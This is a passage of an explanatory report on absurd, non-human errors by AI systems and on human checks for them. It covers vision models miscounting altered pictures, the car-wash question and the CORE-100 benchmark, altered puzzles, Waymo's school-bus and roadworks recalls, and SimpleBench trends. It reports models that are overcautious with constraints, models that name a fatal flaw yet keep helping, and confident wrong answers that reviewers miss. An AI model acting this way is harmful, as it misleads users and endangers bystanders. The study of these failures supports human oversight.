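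The two researchers also sorted the mistakes by type. The older models often missed important objects, named them wrongly, left them out of the description or invented things that weren't there. These errors had almost disappeared in the newer models, though an early version of Gemini mistook a wall lamp for a gun. The newer models' descriptions still sometimes depended on different parts of a picture from people's, which the researchers tested by covering a third of the picture at a time. This difference affected the quality of the descriptions less than any other type of error.

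This is good evidence that vision-language models have improved enormously, but weak evidence about rare errors. If a model makes no gross errors on 200 pictures, its true rate of such errors could still be as high as 1.5%, at 95% confidence. ViT-3B's rate on ImageNet, just under 1%, would produce only one or two gross errors in 200 pictures. The task also never required counting, because each model wrote only one sentence and was told to leave out objects that didn't help explain the scene. Murlidaran and Eckstein warn that their results don't show human-level vision in general, and they mention counting as a known weakness.

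In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested five leading models on pictures of familiar animals with one extra leg, such as a five-legged dog. The models counted the legs correctly about 2% of the time, although they had made no mistakes on a sample of unaltered pictures. The full test also included altered logos and flags, and most of the wrong answers across it would have been correct for the normal versions.

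In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) repeated the idea with newer models and a proper human baseline. They made 554 pairs of pictures, each with one normal version and one with an unusual number of some part, such as a rabbit with four ears or a car with six wheels. Observers chose from four possible counts.

| | Normal pictures | Altered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| People | 98.9% | 97.5% |
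| 16 models, average | 91.6% | 49.5% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 47.5% |

The human figures are majority votes among 25 people who saw each picture for a few seconds. Voting hides individual mistakes, so a single person would probably score lower, but the gap between people and models is much too large to be explained by this. In about 77% of their mistakes on altered pictures, the models gave the usual count for that object. These mistakes meet the strict definition of non-human errors, and the human baseline was measured.

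The models seem to recognise the animal and then recall how many legs it should have. Replacing the word "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the picture itself must be enough to trigger the usual answer. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy by 4.3 percentage points, and so did warning the models that some pictures were fake. Letting four of the open models reason before answering added 3.8 points. None of these changes came close to closing the gap.

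The very best systems could do better. Alzahrani and colleagues switched reasoning off in the main test, and they never tested the two commercial models, Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, with it on. The pictures, such as one of a four-eared rabbit, are also artificial, and few people need software to count parts in images like these. But the models did worst when the researchers had removed a part, such as one of a dog's legs. They then gave the usual count about two-thirds of the time, compared with a quarter to a third when the researchers had added parts. That would be a serious weakness in a system that inspects products for missing screws.

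*Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5 scored 78% on normal pictures but 47% on altered ones, averaged over five kinds of task. The questions first reminded the model of the usual answer, which made them harder than ordinary questions. Adding a close-up of the altered part helped GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, but it did little for several open models and sometimes made them worse. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* reports on BabyVision-Mini, a test of basic visual skills on which most leading models of the GPT-5.2 generation scored below the average three-year-old. A preview version of Gemini 3 Pro beat the three-year-olds but scored about 20 points below six-year-olds. Gemini 3 is also one of the models that described film stills about as well as the best human writers.

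### Detecting non-human errors automatically

If absurd errors leave a trace in a classifier's output, a program might catch them more cheaply than a person could. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates built such a program for the pet classifier described earlier, which confused cats with dogs in about 10% of web pictures. It works like this:

1. The classifier gives each of the 37 breeds a probability.
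2. A second model looks only at these probabilities and predicts whether the top answer is wrong.
3. If so, a third model predicts whether the classifier has confused two breeds of the same species or mistaken a cat for a dog (or a dog for a cat).
4. If it predicts a confusion of species, the program switches to the most probable breed of the other species.

For example, if the classifier gives 45% to Siamese cat and 30% to Chihuahua, and the two extra models both flag an error, the program changes the answer to Chihuahua. The process adds a tenth of a millisecond per picture.

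The second model reduced confusions between cats and dogs by about 8%, from 1,843 to 1,702. Someone glancing at the pictures would have caught nearly all of them. Because the second model never sees the picture, it is likely to miss confident errors, just as people do when they are sent only the doubtful cases. When it flagged an answer as wrong, the answer was correct 38% of the time.

The two researchers then applied the method to medical images, where they count any confusion between malignant and benign as a non-human error. The results depend a lot on which direction the confusion went:

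| Error | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Skin: benign lesion called malignant | 153 | 75 |
| Skin: malignant lesion called benign | 67 | 70 |
| Prostate: benign tissue called malignant | 55 | 52 |
| Prostate: malignant tissue called benign | 136 | 115 |

For prostate tissue, the program mainly reduced missed cancers, which is what a doctor would want. For skin, the paper reports a 34% fall in dangerous errors, but all of that came from fewer false alarms. Missed cancers rose slightly, from 67 to 70, which could easily be chance. Taken at face value, the counts show 78 fewer false alarms and three more missed cancers. That is worthwhile only if a missed cancer is less than 26 times as bad as a false alarm, and many patients would say it is worse than that.

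The skin results also add to the earlier doubts about calling such errors "non-human". Doctors regularly call harmless lesions suspicious, often on purpose, because an unnecessary biopsy does less harm than a missed melanoma. Some of the 153 false alarms may be ones that no dermatologist would have raised, but the study has no human answers to compare them with.

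## The car wash question and other altered puzzles

Vision-language models tend to report four legs when shown a picture of a dog with five. Chatbots can make a similar mistake with text, giving the usual answer to a familiar-looking question even when one detail makes that answer absurd.

The best-known example spread across social media in February 2026. A user of the social network Mastodon told four chatbots that they wanted to wash their car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, then asked whether to walk or drive. All four recommended walking, as Li, Zhang and colleagues recount in *The Model Says Walk* (2026). Walking makes sense for most trips of 50 metres, but this user had to drive because the car needed to be at the car wash.

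### Fifty-three models and 10,000 people

Wunderlich (2026), in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, asked 53 models the car wash question through Opper, a company that gives developers access to many AI systems. Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. On the first run, 11 chose "drive". Wunderlich then asked every model ten more times. Only five chose "drive" every time, and 33 never did.

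The scores didn't follow general ability very closely. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small model from an older generation, got ten out of ten, while GPT-5.2 got zero. A right answer didn't always show understanding. Perplexity's Sonar passed the single run by arguing that walking burns calories, and that producing the food to replace them pollutes more than driving 50 metres. In the ten later runs it made the same argument but concluded every time that the user should walk.

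Many people objected that humans would fail too. To test this, Wunderlich had Rapidata, a company that collects human judgements, show the question and the same two options to 10,000 people, and 71.5% said drive. By Wunderlich's scores, 46 of the 53 models did worse, although GPT-5 was close at seven out of ten.

A 71.5% success rate is surprisingly low for such an easy question. With 10,000 answers, chance could shift the figure by only about one percentage point, so the uncertainty is about who answered and how carefully. Wunderlich's post doesn't explain how Rapidata recruited participants or whether it screened out those who tapped at random, and it describes them as having "no time to think". If everyone who read the question properly said drive and the rest guessed, 57% of participants would have been guessing. That seems high, so some people probably got it wrong even after reading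 it properly. But the success rate among attentive people could be from about 70% to nearly 100%.

The comparison with GPT-5 is also uneven, because the human figure is the share of people who got the question right once, while GPT-5's score is how often a single model got it right. A person who understands why the car matters will presumably answer correctly again the next day, but GPT-5 can get the question right and then get it wrong a minute later.

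### Removing the reason to drive

A chatbot that says "drive" may have taken into account that the car has to be there, or it may just favour driving as the safer answer to questions like this. Li and colleagues tell the two apart by removing the hidden constraint, the unstated fact that decides the answer. If the user only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash, walking is fine. A model will switch to "walk" if it tracks the constraint, but not if it simply favours driving.

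The team built a benchmark called CORE-100 on this idea. It has 100 pairs of everyday questions, each with two possible answers, and the two versions in a pair differ by only a few words. In one pair, changing "couch" to "lamp" removes the constraint, because a couch is too heavy to carry and a lamp isn't. The score is called selectivity:

selectivity = share of answers that respect the constraint when it applies − share that respect it when it doesn't

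Suppose a model answers each version seven times. It chooses the cautious option, which is right for the couch, all seven times for the couch and five times for the lamp. Its selectivity is 7/7 − 5/7, or about 0.29. A perfect model would score 1, while a model that always chose the cautious option would score 0, even though it got every couch question right.

Trained human raters decided the correct answers. Five of them judged each version, and a pair could stay in only if at least four of the five agreed on each answer. The table shows four of the ten models, with the raters for comparison:

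| | Respects the constraint when it applies | Applies it when it is absent | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

The human score is somewhat flattering, since the same ratings decided which pairs to keep. Even so, only DeepSeek V4 Pro beat it.

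All ten models applied an absent constraint more often than they missed a real one. A test made up only of questions like the car wash one would therefore make every model look better than it is. The size of the effect follows from the definitions:

overstatement = ½ × (rate of applying absent constraints − rate of missing real ones)

GPT-5.4 gets 91.6% of the questions with a constraint right, but only 80.5% when both versions are counted, a gap of ½ × (0.306 − 0.084), or about 0.11. Claude Opus 4.6 got every question with a constraint right, but in 19 of the 100 pairs it still gave the cautious answer after the constraint was removed.

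The human raters also leaned towards caution, applying an absent constraint in 10% of their ratings and missing a real one in about 4%, so overcaution is a weak example of a non-human error. The models' missed constraints are stranger, and most involved something that had to be at the destination. On the 16 pairs of this kind, GPT-5.4 respected the constraint 47% of the time and Llama 4 Scout 28%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro always did. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models recommended driving only 46% of the time on average.

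The car wash question seems to have failed the human check. The code it had in an earlier benchmark by the same team appears on a list of 15 scenarios that Li and colleagues rejected after one rewrite. The raters may have disagreed about the answer, felt unsure, or found one of the versions unnatural. Any of these would be another reason not to rely too heavily on this one question.

Some apparent fixes also look worse under paired scoring. Telling GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions before answering raised its score by nine percentage points on the earlier benchmark, whose pairs were much less closely matched. On CORE-100, the same instruction lowered the model's selectivity by 0.04, mainly because it applied more constraints that weren't there. Li and colleagues tried three such instructions on four models, and only one of the 12 combinations gave a statistically reliable improvement,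 also of 0.04.

A second AI can reintroduce the bias when it grades the answers. GPT-5.4 graded a sample of responses using notes that mentioned the constraint. On questions where the constraint no longer applied, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong. It made no mistakes on 480 responses when the notes gave only the question and the correct answer.

### A short walk outweighs the car

To see how much the distance affects the answer, Li and colleagues turned to seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect. They read off the probabilities of "walk" and "drive" directly, before the model had written anything, and turned them into a score:

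score = log(probability of "walk" ÷ probability of "drive")

A positive score favours walking. The team calculated the score for a car wash and a coffee shop at the same 14 distances, from 10 metres to 100 kilometres.

Distance should affect whether someone walks or drives to a coffee shop, but not to a car wash. If needing the car determined the decision, the car wash score would stay below zero however short the trip. Instead, in all seven models, it fell gradually as the distance grew, much like the coffee shop score, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.97 between the two curves. Needing the car lowered the whole curve by a roughly constant amount but didn't flatten it.

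At 10 metres, Qwen3-32B's coffee shop score is 8.4, which means odds of about 4,400 to 1 in favour of walking. Its car wash score is 4.9, or about 130 to 1. The scores favour driving to the coffee shop by 5 kilometres and to the car wash by 2 kilometres. So the need for the car does push the model towards driving, but a short enough distance outweighs it.

GPT-OSS-120B was the only one of the seven to get the car wash question right, and its score also falls with distance. Its answer is "drive" because its bias towards walking is weak for any destination, and it already answers "drive" for a coffee shop 500 metres away. In Wunderlich's test, which also asked for a reason, the same model was right in only one of ten runs, so a correct answer to one version of the question is weak evidence that a model will get another version right.

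These probabilities describe snap answers, mostly from fairly small models, and a model that reasons first might do better. *Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) tested this on one small model, Qwen3-8B. The model's answer was to walk in 85% to 100% of sampled runs in every condition, whether or not it reasoned at length first. Adding to the prompt that the car was parked in the driveway didn't fix the problem. An early run seemed to show that reasoning helped, but many of those responses had hit the length limit before reaching an answer.

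Jo also used a second model, trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity, to look for Qwen3-8B's answer just before it appeared. The second model's reading was "walk" in 15 of 22 runs (68%), compared with 17% of readings on unrelated text. The reading was also "walk" in five of the six runs that ended in "drive". This fits the idea that Qwen3-8B initially leans towards walking and occasionally switches to driving. But the sample is tiny, and rewording the question to the second model changed its readings a lot.

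Other failures happen even though the model has the relevant knowledge. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,145 requests that could never work, such as refuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station, and added figures that invited calculation. Claude Opus 4.7, the best of the 12 models, identified the problem and declined the request only 55% of the time. GLM-5.1 recognised the problem but helped anyway in 44% of cases. Models that noticed the problem but went along with the request could often state the underlying fact correctly when asked about it separately.

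The failure rates are a poor guide to everyday use, because the team selected and rewrote requests to make a strong model fail. But the results show that a chatbot can mention a plan's fatal flaw and then continue planning. Someone skimming the reply might see the warning and assume that the plan accounts for it.

### Famous puzzles with the difficulty removed

The first altered puzzles were arithmetic problems. GSM-Symbolic, a test from 2024, changed the numbers in school maths problems and added irrelevant information, and common models' scores fell, according to *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025). By April 2025, models coped well with new numbers alone, so Yan, Xu and colleagues told the people writing the test for *Recitation over Reasoning* not to rely on such changes. Newer tests alter a problem so that the familiar method no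 longer gives the right answer.

Malek and colleagues did this to 97 well-known puzzles, making small edits that removed the difficulty, and called the results "unpuzzles". In one of the originals, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour?

The answer is no. Each meeting lowers two of the counts by one and raises the third by two, so the difference between any two counts either stays the same or changes by three. For all the chameleons to match, the other two colours must both end at zero, so the difference between them must also be zero. But the differences start at 2, 2 and 4, and changes of three can't bring any of these to zero.

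The unpuzzle starts with 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so the purple and yellow ones can pair off until all the chameleons end up maroon. OpenAI's o1 correctly answered yes, but it adapted the original puzzle's argument about what can't change and never described the pairing.

Every model did worse on the easy versions. GPT-4o fell from 75% on the puzzles to 20% on the unpuzzles, and o1 from 87% to 60%. OpenAI's o3 had the smallest drop, from 88% to 74%. About a fifth of o1's unpuzzle answers were wrong because they reproduced the original solution almost exactly.

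To test whether the familiar wording caused the errors, Malek and colleagues rewrote 64 of the unpuzzles with a new setting and the same logic. The chameleons became football fans who switch to a third team whenever they meet a rival. All nine models in this comparison did better on the rewritten versions, with GPT-4o rising from 33% to 52%. Recalling the known solution therefore explains part of the failure, but even o3 got only 80% of the rewritten questions right, so something else must be causing mistakes too.

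Yan and colleagues found even larger drops with 158 pairs of text problems in Chinese, mostly at primary school level. In one original problem, two cars 300 kilometres apart drive towards each other at 60 and 70 kilometres an hour, and the question is when they will meet. In the altered version they drive away from each other, so they never meet. Scores fell by 52 percentage points on average, and DeepSeek-R1's fell from 86% to 23%.

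*Phantom Recall* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles. Leading models were nearly perfect on the originals, but the best model on the variants, o3, got 60% right. In one well-known riddle, a condemned man must choose a room, and the safe one is full of lions that haven't eaten for three years, because they must be dead. When a variant changed three years to three days, a model still chose that room, explaining that the lions would be dead or too weak to hurt anyone.

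Some of the other answers are debatable. In one variant, a dog crosses a river in heavy rain without using the bridge or getting any fur wet. The official answer is that the dog is bald, and the graders marked "the river is frozen" as wrong. Another variant says that three ants on a triangle "randomly pick the clockwise direction", and asks how likely they are to collide. The official answer is zero, but a reader could reasonably think the writer meant a random direction. Questions like these probably make the models look somewhat worse than they are. The paper says people do much better, but it reports results only for models.

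### When more reasoning restores the old answer

Some results suggest that step-by-step reasoning helps with the altered puzzles, which are easy once the solver pays attention to the change. On the unpuzzles, o1 scored three times as high as GPT-4o, and on the Phantom Recall variants, o3 scored twice as high as GPT-4o. But o1 and o3 may have scored higher because they differ from GPT-4o in other ways.

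It is more informative to compare the same model with long reasoning on and off. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, did this with PuzzleTrivial, a set of 80 questions based on ten classic puzzles that they had altered to make them trivial. All the models were told to reason step by step, so the comparison is between a short explanation and a long one. The table combines some of their results with those of Yan and colleagues:

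| Altered problems | Model | Long reasoning off | Long reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| PuzzleTrivial | Qwen3-32B | 68% | 37% |
| PuzzleTrivial | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73% | 53% |
| PuzzleTrivial | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66% | 66% |
| Yan and colleagues' text problems | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27% | 25% |
| Yan and colleagues' text problems | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 21% | 24% |

Long reasoning made little difference in three of these comparisons and lowered scores a lot in the other two. Malek and colleagues found a similar drop on the 64 unpuzzles, where Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 53% and its reasoning version 36%. There were exceptions, such as QwQ-32B, a reasoning model that scored 38% on PuzzleTrivial, compared with 30% for the model it was built from.

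The models' reasoning shows where they go wrong. In a classic problem, a breeding pair of rabbits multiplies according to the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. Jang and colleagues made the first pair "permanently infertile", so the number of rabbits never changes. Qwen3-32B got this right with long reasoning off, but with it on, the model dismissed the literal reading as trivial, took the infertility to be temporary, and went back to the Fibonacci sequence. In another example, a model was told that a puzzle was not the Tower of Hanoi, a famous puzzle about moving discs between pegs, but treated this as a typing error.

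Cutting the reasoning short is not a good general solution. Jang and colleagues also added unusual conditions to problems from the AIME, a difficult American maths competition. A strict limit on reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's score on 34 altered problems from 30% to 51%, but lowered its score on the original versions from 73% to 29%. Most users would rather have the model that does well on ordinary hard problems, even if it sometimes overlooks a change and solves the original problem instead.

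### Are these just trick questions?

A natural defence of the models is that these questions break the normal rules of conversation. People usually mention only what matters and ask questions that have an answer. Asking whether to walk or drive to a car wash implies that both are possible, so perhaps the car is already there. Asking when two cars will meet implies that they will. If a detail makes a familiar problem absurd, the most likely explanation may well be a typo.

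Yan and colleagues tested part of this defence by telling the models that the problems contained no mistakes and that they should follow the literal wording. If the models had only been correcting supposed errors, this should have closed most of the 52-percentage-point gap, but it closed only about five points on average. Some models improved more, with o1 rising from 30% to 41%. Showing o1 five other altered problems with their answers, so that it could expect a trick, raised its score to 44%.

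The defence works better for problems with no solution, where the question is misleading. GPT-4.5 identified only 13% of these at first, but 58% when given the instruction to read literally and one worked example of an unsolvable problem. DeepSeek-R1 improved from 3% to only 11%.

If most odd details in real questions are typing errors, a model that quietly corrects them will usually be helpful. But it will go badly wrong when the user means exactly what they wrote, and the user may not notice because the answer will look normal. A better response would point out the odd detail and state the assumption.

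The models' mistakes on CORE-100 are harder to excuse as a reaction to strange questions, because the human raters faced the same wording. They still respected the real constraints 96% of the time, even though they could answer "both", "depends" or "neither". Rapidata's participants did much worse on the car wash question, which suggests the human baseline for this kind of question depends heavily on how carefully people read.

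### What a person could catch

CORE-100 gives a rough idea of what a sanity check would achieve. If GPT-5.4 answered 1,000 such questions, half with a real constraint and half without, it would miss about 42 real constraints and apply about 153 that aren't there, at its measured rates. An attentive checker would probably veto nearly all of the 42 answers that miss a real constraint, since advice like walking to a tyre fitter is a gross error. Driving to pick up a gift card is wasteful but works, so a checker looking only for gross errors would let it pass. The check would remove the most absurd mistakes but leave nearly four-fifths of the total.

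A full review would do better here, because the raters were more accurate than GPT-5.4 on both kinds of question. Reviewing DeepSeek V4 Pro's answers would help much less. It missed 0.7% of the real constraints, while the raters missed about 4%, so a checker who reasoned no better than the raters would miss them more often than the model.

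## Driverless cars with fewer crashes and strange mistakes

A chatbot that recommends walking to the car wash does no harm unless someone follows the advice, but a driverless car acts on its own mistakes. Waymo, which is owned by Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several US cities. They crash less often than human drivers do, but they have passed stopped school buses, driven into closed roadworks and blocked junctions during a power cut. Waymo employs people who help the cars remotely, so its record also shows what one kind of human check can and can't do.

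### The crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, according to its own safety analysis. To estimate how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance, the company uses police records and mileage from the same counties, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. For injury crashes, it also raises the human figure to account for the roughly 32% that are not reported to police. The estimate covers all human drivers, including drunk and drowsy ones.

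| Crashes over the same distance | Human drivers (expected) | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | −95% |
| Any injury | about 1,020 | about 180 | −82% |
| Injury, vehicles colliding at a junction | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Injury, pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Injury, cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Injury, one vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | −48% |

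The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, did a separate analysis that counted only crashes a person would typically report to the police (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). Over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo had 68% fewer of these crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The reduction was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin Waymo's rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers, although the sample there was small.

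The IIHS study also suggests that rear-end crashes fell least because better software can do less to stop another driver from hitting the car from behind. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, as Smart Cities Dive reports, but other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo's cars only 40% less often.

Waymo's cars haven't yet driven enough miles to compare deaths separately. Crash figures are still more useful than average accuracy because they sort errors by the harm they caused. But they leave out dangerous errors that happen to hurt nobody.

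### Driving past stopped school buses

In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing the road. In September 2025, Waymo's cars began slowing or stopping for these buses and then driving past them.

Waymo gave the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. Waymo's software is designed to keep its cars out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A new release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. It could then treat a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and drive the car on to clear the road.

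NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17. Waymo finished updating the software on November 17 and announced a formal recall of 3,067 vehicles in December. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. The company believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

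Austin's school district had documented 23 violations by late January, including some after the recall, Education Week (2026) reports. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles because most of the incidents it had identified came after the software fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA will decide whether the fix was adequate. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

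It's debatable whether this counts as a non-human error, since people pass school buses illegally too. Waymo looked at how often people do this before deciding on the recall, but NHTSA's published filing gives no figures. The reason for the error is stranger than the error. A person who passes a bus is usually impatient or not paying attention, whereas these cars had detected the bus, stopped, and then left to be helpful. The reason hardly matters to a human checker, because anyone who can see the flashing lights knows that the car should stay stopped.

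### How a car asks a person for help

When Waymo's software can't interpret a situation confidently, it sends a question to a human "remote assistance" agent, who looks at the car's camera images and replies. The agent can also suggest a path or mark a lane as closed, but doesn't steer or brake. The software decides how to use the advice.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, gives a preliminary account of a remote assistance error in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the morning of January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up children. The car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", although the red lights were flashing and both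 stop arms were out. The car then drove past the bus.

Here the software had done the right thing, and the human check undid it. Five other vehicles, presumably with people driving, passed the same bus while it was stopped. The NTSB hasn't yet explained the agent's answer, but its account shows that people don't always recognise a gross error, even when asked directly about the one thing that matters.

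An invented example shows how accurate the agents need to be. Suppose that Waymo's cars meet 1,000 stopped school buses and, without help, would wrongly pass 10 of them. The cars request help from agents at 100 of the buses, including 4 of those 10. If agents give the wrong answer 2% of the time, they prevent nearly four violations but cause about two at buses where the car would have waited, so the total falls from 10 to 8. If agents are wrong more than 4% of the time, they cause more violations than they prevent.

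### Errors the car doesn't ask about

In the same example, six violations would remain even if the agents made no mistakes, because the car never sends them a query about those buses. As in the face-matching study, a check that depends on the machine's uncertainty can't catch a mistake the machine makes with high confidence.

Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles after its cars entered stretches of freeway closed for roadworks 13 times in April and May 2026, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In Phoenix, the cars didn't recognise signs closing the entry ramps. In the San Francisco Bay Area, seven cars drove between the cones marking a closed lane, all on the same day. Waymo says the cars had failed to recognise the roadworks, had put too much weight on avoiding other hazards, or both. A car that fails to recognise a closure is unlikely to request human help with it.

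Noticing a problem isn't always enough either. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo on a road with a 40 mph limit detected flood water that might be too deep to cross, but continued at a lower speed. This resembles the chatbots that mentioned a fatal flaw in a plan and then kept planning. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers the resulting recall of 3,791 vehicles. As an interim remedy, Waymo kept its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding, which doesn't depend on the car registering uncertainty or on an agent.

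Some crashes also happen too fast for a remote agent to prevent. In January 2026, a Waymo travelling at 17 mph hit a child who had run out from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica. The child had minor injuries. According to the NTSB, an agent called the emergency services after the collision and later directed the car to the kerb. This wasn't an absurd mistake, and a human driver might have hit the child too.

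### When too many cars ask at once

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars are supposed to treat a dark light as a four-way stop. Waymo later said they crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. Sometimes, though, a car first requested confirmation from an agent that it was safe to cross. So many requests came in at once that agents fell behind, and some cars stood waiting and added to the traffic jams. Waymo suspended its service in the city that evening.

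It doesn't take many questions per car to cause this. Imagine 1,000 cars and ten agents who each need 30 seconds per question, so that together they can answer 20 a minute. If each car normally asks once every two hours, about eight questions arrive each minute and the agents can easily keep up. In a power cut, each car might reach a confusing junction after every five minutes of driving. Once the agents are constantly busy, the average delay is:

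delay per question = (number of cars ÷ questions answered per minute) − minutes of driving between questions

That gives 1,000 ÷ 20 − 5, or 45 minutes. About 900 of the 1,000 cars would be stopped at any moment, and keeping them moving would take about 90 agents instead of ten.

A company can plan for a steady number of unrelated requests for human help, but a queue forms when a power cut triggers requests from every car in the area at the same time. After the outage, Waymo said it would give its cars more information about power failures so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This should shorten the queue, but a person will also check fewer of the crossings.

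### A person in the driver's seat

The older kind of check was a safety driver who watched the road and could take over at any time. An attentive driver can catch errors that the software misses. In March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software had detected her more than five seconds earlier but kept reclassifying her and failed to predict her path. The safety driver had been looking at a phone until about a second before the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

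That was one driver in one early system, but the problem is more general. IIHS warns that supervising partly automated cars is monotonous and tires people's attention, and that many drivers trust the technology too much. Remote agents avoid some of this because they answer a specific question, but they see only the situations the car flags.

A safety driver could have the narrower job of guarding against one known fault. Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop driving during the hours when school buses were running, and the company refused. The safety researcher Phil Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, points out that Waymo could also have put safety drivers in the cars. A driver who knew about the fault would only have to keep the car stopped whenever a bus had its lights flashing. This is close to a sanity check, and it would be needed for only a few hours a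 day, until Waymo had shown that its fix worked. Waymo would have to pay the drivers, and they might still fail to notice a bus, but it would keep the better driving its software provides the rest of the time.

### Do the strange errors cancel the gain?

On the evidence so far, driverless cars' strange mistakes don't cancel out their safety advantage. Waymo's crash figures already include any injuries these mistakes cause on ordinary streets, and they are still far better than those for human drivers. The remaining worry is a disaster that hasn't happened yet, such as a car hitting several children as they get off a bus.

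Suppose no strange error has caused a disaster of this kind in 271 million miles. At 95% confidence, the true rate could still be as high as one in about 90 million miles. Waymo's figures suggest that its cars avoid about 18 crashes with serious injuries or deaths over that distance. So even at the highest plausible rate, each disaster would have to be worse than about 18 such crashes to outweigh the gain. This assumes the cars keep driving in similar conditions. Freeways and snowy cities could have different risks, and the roadworks incidents happened on freeways, which Waymo's comparison leaves out.

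The comparison with human drivers is a reason to let the cars drive, but it doesn't show that remote assistance makes them safe. Waymo says remote assistance has helped it expand safely. Its published crash rates cover the cars and their remote agents together, so they can't show how many crashes the agents prevent or cause. To find out, Waymo could record what the software would have done without each agent's answer, then simulate both choices.

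People have also caught errors by reviewing the cars' behavior afterwards. Waymo's engineers found the school bus fault while investigating a rise in violations, and cameras on Austin's buses recorded further cases after the recall. People reviewing this footage can take as long as they need and don't have to wait for a car to request help. A successful correction would then reach the whole fleet, but it would come too late for anyone hurt before the review.

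## Do newer and larger models still make absurd errors?

The Go programs, image classifiers, chatbots and driverless cars described so far all made gross errors, but many of those versions are already out of date. If each generation makes fewer such errors and they will soon disappear, human checks will be needed only temporarily. The second premise of the case for sanity checks is that these errors will persist as accuracy rises. One way to test this is to ask successive generations of models the same questions.

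### A warning from 2024

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, Nature, 2024) gave an influential early answer, which was pessimistic. The study compared older and newer models from three families, including OpenAI's GPT. "Instructable" models have been trained further to follow instructions, partly with human feedback.

The newer models got more questions right, and like people they did better on easy questions than on hard ones. But the study found no level of difficulty at which users could rely on the models completely. Older models often avoided questions they couldn't answer, while newer ones more often gave a wrong answer that sounded sensible. People checking the answers frequently missed these mistakes.

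The strongest model in that study was a version of GPT-4, which is now several generations old. Newer models do much better on the kind of question that people find easy.

### SimpleBench scores since 2024

SimpleBench has just over 200 multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, each with six options. They test reasoning about space, time and social behaviour, and some are trick questions. An invented question in this style might ask where the water is after someone turns a full glass of water upside down over a table and then carries the glass to the kitchen.

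In SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models*, the team reports that nine people without specialist knowledge averaged 83.7%. When the benchmark was new, the best model was OpenAI's o1-preview, at 41.7%. The table shows the best listed score for each of three companies at three points:

| | Models from 2024 | November 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o1-preview, 41.7% | GPT-5 Pro, 61.6% | GPT-6 Astra Pro, 86.5% |
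| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 41.4% | Claude 4.1 Opus, 60.0% | Claude Fable 5.1, 86.6% |
| Google | Experimental Gemini, 31.1% | Gemini 3 Pro, 76.4% | Gemini 3.8 Flash, 82.4% |

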